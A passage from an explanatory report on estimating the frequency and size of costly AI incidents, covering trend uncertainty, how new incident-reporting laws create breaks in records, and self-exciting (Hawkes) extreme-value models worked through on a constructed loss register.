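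Estimates can remain quite uncertain even with longer records. Rootzén and Katz had 75 years of data on heavy winter rain at Manjimup in Western Australia. They tried trends in all three parameters of the distribution and kept only one, a slow decline in the typical yearly maximum. They estimated the level with a 5% chance of being exceeded from 2011 to 2060 at 121 millimetres, with a standard error of 36.

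According to Rootzén and Katz, this uncertainty has made people reluctant to give up stationarity, and some would rather add a safety factor to a stationary estimate. This is simpler, but choosing the factor requires some idea of the trend. In the table, the right factor ranges from 1.4 to 2 depending on how the rate develops, and an analyst who had never looked at the trend would have no basis for choosing within that range.

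Both sides of this argument are stronger for AI than for dikes. Recorded AI attacks grew about 2.5-fold from 2025 to 2026, so a constant rate is a much worse description than it is for floods. But extrapolating is also more dangerous. Another five years of growth at that pace would bring nearly 20,000 recorded attacks a year, and nobody should base a premium on that projection.

A reasonable compromise is to use the rate from the last two or three years, assume it holds for a year or so, and then estimate it again. In the constructed register, the last two years would have about 17 losses, or between 8 and 9 a year. If growth continued at 25%, the true rate next year would be 12, so this estimate would still be too low, but much closer than 5. Over one month the form of the trend hardly matters, since 25% a year is only about 2% a month. Rootzén and Katz similarly recommend updating risk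 estimates regularly and testing how much they depend on the assumptions.

### New reporting duties will create breaks

Laws that require companies to report incidents will change how many are detected, but on known dates, which makes the breaks in the data easier to handle. In July 2025, Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found that only China and the European Union had adopted such mandates for general-purpose AI. China's rules require companies to report "illegal content", so a count of those reports would be quite different from a count of harms.

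Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The Act has generally applied since 2 August 2026. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reproduces the amended text, lists the exceptions to that date. Article 73 is not among them, but the sections that determine which systems are high-risk are.

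*Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, gives the new dates for those sections. They apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring, education or law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products such as toys and medical devices. Article 73 therefore seems to be formally in force in December 2026 but to apply to almost nothing. An analyst should expect two breaks, each in a different kind of incident, instead of one in August 2026.

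Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has had the power to enforce them since August 2026. For the most capable models, these duties include reporting serious incidents. A report to a regulator changes a public database only if the regulator or the company publishes it, so the duties could improve what officials know without causing a visible break in the database.

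American state laws may have little effect on the records. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which all define a reportable incident in the same way. Three of the four categories require actual harm, and one threshold is more than $1 billion in damage, over 40 times the largest loss we would expect in the constructed register. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena doubt that even the Hugging Face breach clearly qualifies. The reports also need little more than a date and a short summary, which would help with finding clusters but not with fitting a tail.

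When a reporting duty takes effect, the old and new records should stay separate, and the old search should continue for a while alongside the new one. Comparing the two over that period shows what share of incidents the old search was finding. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the US regulator's reporting systems, so an analyst can estimate the total by dividing the reported count by 0.91.

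For AI, the estimate would be much rougher at first. Suppose that in the first year of a new reporting duty, companies report 25 losses above $1 million, and the old search finds 5 of them. That suggests a detection rate of 20%, but the 95% interval is 7% to 41%. If the old search also found 5 losses a year before the duty began, the true rate in those years could have been about 12 to 73 a year. Three years of overlap with the same proportions would narrow the interval for the detection rate to roughly 12% to 31%.

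## Estimating the risk in the weeks after a major incident

A trend hardly changes the risk over a single month, but a recent incident can change it a lot. A short-term estimate therefore needs a rate that rises after each incident and then falls back. *Estimating value-at-risk* (Chavez-Demoulin, Davison and McNeil, 2005) introduced a model of this kind for extreme returns in financial markets. Such models, now called self-exciting peaks-over-threshold models, use a self-exciting process for the dates of exceedances and, usually, a generalized Pareto distribution for their severity.

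### A rate that depends on recent incidents

In a common version of the model, the rate of exceedances at time t, per year, is

λ(t) = μ + Σ nβe^(−β(t−t_i)),

where the sum runs over the dates t_i of all earlier exceedances. The background rate, μ, covers incidents that no earlier incident triggered. Each exceedance immediately adds nβ to the rate, and β sets how fast that addition fades. The average delay between an incident and one it directly triggers is 1/β years. Over time, each addition produces n further incidents on average, so n is the branching ratio and the long-run rate is still μ/(1 − n).

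In the constructed example, let μ be 2.5 a year, n be 0.5 and β be 12 a year. The average delay is then one month, and the long-run rate is 5 losses a year, as before. After a long quiet spell the rate is close to 2.5. A new exceedance adds 0.5 × 12 = 6, which brings it to 8.5.

To forecast the following weeks, write m for the expected rate. The part of m above the background fades at 12 times its own size per year. Meanwhile new incidents arrive at rate m, and each adds 6. The expected rate therefore changes by

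12(2.5 − m) + 6m = −6(m − 5)

per year. It moves towards 5, and the gap closes exponentially. Starting from 8.5, the expected rate after t years is

5 + 3.5e^(−6t).

The excess over the long-run rate halves about every six weeks. The direct effect of one incident halves in three weeks, but the incidents it triggers keep the rate up for longer.

This rate adds up to 0.65 expected exceedances over the next month, compared with 0.42 in an average month. One in 50 exceedances is above $25.3 million, so the expected number above that level is 0.013, compared with the 0.0083 that the return period implies.

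The risk after an exceedance is lowest when the exceedance follows a quiet spell. Most exceedances occur when the rate is already high. Averaged over all exceedances, the expected rate afterwards is 5 + 9e^(−6t), which gives a risk of 2.0% for the next month. After a long quiet spell with no new exceedance, the rate is half the long-run rate and the risk for the next month is only 0.5%, so the return period overstates the risk.

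The low figure offers little reassurance, though, because with n = 0.5, half of all losses come from the background, and the model can't predict when those will occur. Its forecast tends to be lowest just before a new cluster begins.

### If major incidents trigger more, or larger, losses

In the model so far, a $30 million loss raises the incident rate no more than a $1.1 million loss does. That seems unlikely, because a major incident gets more publicity and may reveal a flaw that many companies share. Gresnigt, Kole and Franses (2014), in *Interpreting Financial Market Crashes as Earthquakes*, found that larger falls in the S&P 500 share index triggered more subsequent falls than smaller ones did.

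In their model, the number of triggered events grows exponentially with the size of the first event. This would be a poor choice for the constructed register, where ξ is 0.5, because with any positive ξ the average number of triggered events across losses of all sizes would be infinite, and there would be no long-run rate. A linear effect, one of the forms in *Discretization of Self-Exciting Peaks Over Threshold Models* (2016), avoids this problem as long as ξ is below 1.

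Suppose the average number of losses an incident directly triggers is proportional to its excess over $1 million. The average excess is $4 million, so a loss of $25.3 million has about six times the average excess. If incidents still directly trigger 0.5 losses on average, a loss of this size would directly trigger about three. After a quiet spell, it would raise the rate to 38.5 losses a year. The expected rate t years later is 5 + 33.5e^(−6t) a year, and the expected number of further losses above $25.3 million in the next month is 0.052, about six times the figure for an average month.

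A major incident might also trigger incidents that are larger than usual. In the extreme case, every loss in a cluster is the same size as the first. The chance of another loss above $25.3 million in the month after the first is then about 27%, even if each loss triggers only 0.5 others on average. The risk therefore depends far more on whether large losses trigger other large losses than on how many losses they trigger. A register with 40 losses provides very little evidence about whether they do, because only one or two of those losses are that large.

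Other fields provide some evidence. Gresnigt and colleagues found that extreme market movements were larger on average after several recent ones, or after a big one, than after a calm period. *Bayesian Modelling of Nonstationary Extreme Values Using a Nonparametric Hawkes Process* (Ross and Markwick, 2026) lets the scale σ differ between clusters but keeps the shape ξ the same. This improved forecasts of severity for falls in the S&P 500, for an index of expected market volatility and for wind gusts in the north of England, but barely helped for deaths from terrorism. This is a guess, but an AI incident caused by a faulty update at many companies might behave more like a market crash, and a wave of copied scams more like terrorism.

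### Fitting the timing

The analyst can fit the dates and severities separately if, in the terms Reinhart uses, the severities are "unpredictable marks", meaning that earlier incidents don't affect them. Then σ and ξ come from the same fit as before. For the dates, the analyst looks for the μ, n and β that maximise

Σ log λ(t_i) − ∫ λ(t) dt,

where the integral covers the whole record, from 0 to T. The first term rewards a high rate at the moments when losses happened. The second penalises a high rate at any time, since the model then predicts losses that did not occur. With exponential fading, the integral is simply μT + nΣ(1 − e^(−β(T−t_i))).

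No formula gives the best values, so software has to search for them. Laub and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier work that this function can be extremely flat near its maximum. The search may then fail to converge, or its answer may depend on the arbitrary starting values. Running the fit from several starting points helps.

There are too few AI incidents to estimate n or the average delay precisely, even with better software. Towers and colleagues could estimate both only roughly from 176 mass killings. With 40 events, the interval for n would be about twice as wide and would cover most of the range from 0 to 1. Abraham and colleagues considered self-exciting models for AI incidents but decided the data were too sparse to fit them reliably.

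For a register of 40 losses, trying several plausible values of n therefore seems more honest than reporting one fitted value. The table holds the long-run rate at 5 a year and the average delay at one month, and varies only n. The percentages are the expected number of losses above $25.3 million in the next month, assuming severities are unrelated.

| Branching ratio n (constructed example) | After a long quiet spell | After one exceedance following a quiet spell | The same, if it directly triggers three others | Time for the excess to halve |
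|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.7% | 1.0% | 4.8% | 4 weeks |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 1.3% | 5.2% | 6 weeks |
| 0.8 | 0.2% | 1.7% | 5.7% | 15 weeks |

The choice of n hardly affects the estimate for the month after a major incident, but it greatly affects how long the risk stays high. The estimate for that month also depends on the average delay. With n = 0.5, it rises from 1.3% to 2.4% if the delay is one week instead of one month, and falls to 0.76% if the delay is three months. The last figure is below the long-run average because, with a delay that long, one exceedance after a quiet spell is not enough to bring the rate back to 5.

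If incidents have become more frequent over the years, the analyst should also base μ on the last two or three years.

### When only monthly counts are available

Many AI incidents are dated only to the month, and the model above assumes that no two incidents happen at exactly the same time. Brisley, Ross and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of Multivariate Discrete Hawkes Processes*, faced a similar problem with violent incidents in a forensic psychiatric hospital. Staff recorded the times by hand and usually rounded them to five minutes, so about 11% of incidents shared a time slot with another.

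Their solution was to model the number of incidents in each time slot. The count follows a Poisson distribution, and its mean is the background plus a weighted sum of earlier counts. For monthly data and the values in the constructed example, the expected count is

0.21 + 0.32 × (last month's count) + 0.12 × (the count the month before) + …

where each further weight is 37% of the previous one and all the weights add up to n = 0.5. To turn the expected count into the chance of at least one exceedance, the analyst can use 1 − e^(−expected count), as Bień-Barkowska (2020), in *Looking at Extremes without Going to Extremes*, does for days with extreme market losses. The chance is 19% after a long quiet spell and 41% after a single loss last month. With a constant rate it would always be 34%.

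A monthly model cannot link incidents within the same month. With an average delay of one month, about 37% of directly triggered losses fall in the same calendar month as the loss that triggered them. Weekly counts would reduce the share that cannot be linked to about 11%, but only if the dates are accurate enough to assign each loss to a week.

Brisley and colleagues' model also included whether staff had sounded an alarm, which was audible throughout the hospital. Incidents with an alarm seemed to be followed by more incidents on other wards. The model predicted incidents better than the alternatives they tried. A similar variable for AI incidents could record whether an incident made national news, though publicity also increases reporting. The hospital had logged more than 5,000 incidents, and the researchers left out communal areas with fewer than 40, which was too few for an accurate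 model.

### Responses that lower the risk

In this model an incident can only raise the rate. In practice, companies suspend services, recall products and fix flaws, so the rate may fall below its level before the incident. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, Uber suspended its testing within nine days. According to Abraham and colleagues, regulators in several states opened investigations and the whole sector scaled back.

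Abraham and colleagues describe a cycle of crisis and recovery, in which the record of vehicle incidents returned to its baseline within 6 to 12 months of both the Uber death and the fatal Tesla crash of 2016. The cycle is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The record has so few incidents that one or two extra in a month can look like a crisis. Their chart also shows the make-up of incidents over the preceding 12 months, so a single bad month would take a year to disappear from it.

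Their own before-and-after comparison is less clear. The record shows roughly 0.7 more incidents a month in the six months after the Tesla crash than in the six months before. After the Uber death it shows roughly 0.6 fewer, which they attribute to the quick suspension. They compared 17 events, including crashes, new rules and company decisions, and none had a statistically significant effect. Of the eight events they expected to reduce incidents, three were followed by a fall and four by a rise. But the record averages only three or four incidents in six months, so this comparison would usually miss even a doubling, and it can't show whether deaths were followed by more incidents, fewer or the same number.

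California's mandatory record gives better evidence that a suspension works, since Cruise's collisions almost stopped after it suspended its robotaxis. Cruise could do this because it controlled the fleet, but nobody can recall a deepfake tool that thousands of people have copied. Abraham and colleagues estimate that deepfake risk stayed above its earlier level for 43 months in a row from March 2022.

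They do credit one early policy, introduced by TikTok in August 2020, with a significant reduction in deepfake risk. But their risk measure adjusts for search interest and the supply of tools. Recorded incidents rose from an average of 0.2 a month in the years up to June 2020 to 0.3 in the period that followed, so the risk fell only relative to what their model predicted.

An analyst who knows about a fix can include it in the forecast. Suppose that the $25.3 million loss in the constructed example would directly trigger three others through a shared flaw, and that the supplier repairs the flaw after two weeks. The repair lowers the expected number of further losses above $25.3 million from 0.052 to 0.034 in the first month, and from 0.035 to 0.012 in the second. The reduction is smaller in the first month because many of the triggered losses happen before the repair.

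A suspension can also reduce the background rate, since a system that nobody is using causes no incidents. Pauses in testing, like OpenAI's in July 2026, can do the same. If half of the usual losses came from systems that are now switched off, the analyst should halve μ until those systems return. Laub and colleagues describe more general models in which past events can push the rate below its background level. Fitting one would require a record of several major incidents and the responses to them.

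Past responses also affect the estimate of n. If companies have usually fixed flaws within weeks, the fitted n reflects the triggering that remained after those fixes. That estimate would be too low for an incident involving a publicly downloadable model, because no one can withdraw it.

### Checking the forecast

The analyst can check the model by rescaling time, which means adding up the fitted rate between each exceedance and the next. Each total is the expected number of exceedances in that gap under the model. In the constructed example, a week in a long quiet spell adds 0.05 to the total, and the week after an exceedance that ends such a spell adds 0.15. If the model is right, the totals are independent and follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. Too many very small totals would mean that losses follow one another faster than the model predicts, perhaps because the register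 contains duplicates. If the totals shrink over the years, the background rate has probably risen.

With 40 losses, this check can reveal only large errors. The usual test compares the observed distribution of the totals with the exponential distribution. It would detect a problem only if the two differed somewhere by about 21 percentage points.

A more demanding check compares the self-exciting model's forecasts with those of a constant rate on data that neither has used. The analyst could fit both to the first six years of the register and then forecast each month of the last two, adding new losses to the history as they happen. Each forecast's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, and a higher total means better forecasts. In the month after a lone exceedance, the self-exciting model gives a 41% chance of another and the constant rate gives 34%, so the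 self-exciting model scores better for that month if another follows and worse if none does.

Losses above $25.3 million are too rare to test forecasts against, so it makes sense to score forecasts of losses above $1 million instead. Even then, two years would contain only about ten losses in five clusters, and about three of those clusters would contain a single loss, so either model could score better by luck.

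The choice of dates can matter as much as the choice of model. A cluster of nine losses entered the constructed register in the six weeks after a major incident. If their disclosure dates are spread evenly over those weeks and n = 0.5 for every loss, the expected number of losses above $25.3 million in the following month is 0.045. If the duplicate and the four older losses are removed, and the event dates of the other four are spread over the same six weeks, the expected number falls to 0.024.

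If losses are recorded by event date, the latest weeks are always incomplete because some losses have not been reported yet, so the forecast will tend to be too low. The analyst could rerun it with a few extra losses in those weeks, based on past reporting delays.

### How these models have performed elsewhere

Financial markets provide the best tests, because the records are complete and the dates exact. Extreme losses in these markets can cluster strongly. The S&P 500 fell by 9.5% on 12 March 2020, then fell by between 2.9% and 12% on five of the next twelve trading days. Bień-Barkowska defined an extreme loss as one in the worst 5% of days. Across seven share indexes and three currency pairs, about 45% of such losses came within five trading days of the previous one, compared with about 23% if they were independent.

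In *2T-POT Hawkes model for left- and right-tail conditional quantile forecasts*, Tomlinson, Greenwood and Mucha-Kruczyński (2022) fitted a self-exciting model to six share indexes up to the start of 2015 and tested its daily forecasts until September 2022. For the most extreme 5% of movements and beyond, the model was more reliably accurate than a leading alternative in which the volatility of all returns changes from day to day. In forecasting the very worst losses, Bień-Barkowska's daily version also compared well with three established methods, including a continuous-time self-exciting model.

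These tests cover forecasts only one day ahead, a short horizon for a regulator or insurer. Gresnigt and colleagues tried to forecast market crashes over longer periods. They fitted their model to data from 1957 to September 2008 and tested it on the following five years, which began with the financial crisis. The model gave warnings for a larger share of crashes than of calm periods. In the journal version, *Interpreting financial market crashes as earthquakes* (2015), they report that their warning system did better than ones based on volatility models.

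An estimated 78% to 85% of crash days were triggered by earlier ones. That share may be too high because the estimate assumes a constant background rate over half a century, but an overestimate matters less for forecasting.

Ross and Markwick tested forecasts of both dates and sizes on data they had not used to fit the models. For all four of their series, letting the data determine how triggering fades gave better forecasts than assuming that it fades exponentially, though the gain was much smaller for the S&P 500 and terrorism than for the other two. They did not include a constant-rate model, so their results don't show how much accounting for triggering improves forecasts.

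Their forecasts of the worst event were less impressive. For the S&P 500, the largest fall in the test period exceeded the threshold by 11.3 percentage points, while the model's median forecast was 4.5, with a 90% interval of 1.9 to 12.4. The worst event for the volatility index was also near the top of its interval. For terrorism, the worst day exceeded the threshold by 484 deaths, within an interval of 194 to 2,464. An interval that wide may be correct, but it is little help to an insurer setting a price.

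Triggering can fade slowly. Seismologists have long used a power law to describe how aftershocks die down, and Laub and colleagues quote a finding that activity after large earthquakes can continue for ten years or more. Gresnigt and colleagues also found that a power law fitted market crashes better than exponential decay.

Whether the added risk fades exponentially or as a power law matters for deciding when a warning should end. With exponential fading and an average delay of one month, half of the directly triggered losses occur within three weeks and only about 0.2% occur after six months. A power law with the same three-week median can put 10% of them after six months.

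All this supports self-exciting models for datasets with hundreds of exactly dated exceedances, such as the 687 that Gresnigt and colleagues had. The model may describe AI incidents just as well, but 40 losses would be too few to confirm that.

### A statement with an expiry date

A short-term estimate goes out of date quickly, even if nothing happens. The formula 5 + 3.5e^(−6t) is the forecast made on the day of the exceedance, and it allows for further losses. If none occur, the rate falls faster, as 2.5 + 6e^(−12t), and drops below the long-run average after about four weeks. If the first loss directly triggers three others on average, the rate takes nearly 12 weeks without a new loss to fall below that average. A published estimate should therefore include an expiry date.

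It should also state the long-run level, which remains the better guide for decisions that last for years, and the rule for dating incidents. For the constructed register, after a loss of $25.3 million that follows a quiet spell, the statement could read:

> This estimate, issued on 2 March, includes only losses known that day. The long-run 10-year level is $25.3 million, with a 95% interval of $13 million to $114 million before allowing for clustering. After the loss of 1 March, the chance of another loss above $25.3 million by 31 March is about 5%, compared with 0.8% in an average month. The 5% figure assumes that the loss directly triggers three others of ordinary size. The chance would be about 1.3% if large losses trigger no more incidents than small ones, and about 27% if each loss typically triggers 0.5 others of its own size. Each loss is dated from the day the harm began, not the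 day it became public. The estimate expires on 31 March, or earlier if another loss above $1 million occurs or the supplier repairs or withdraws the system.
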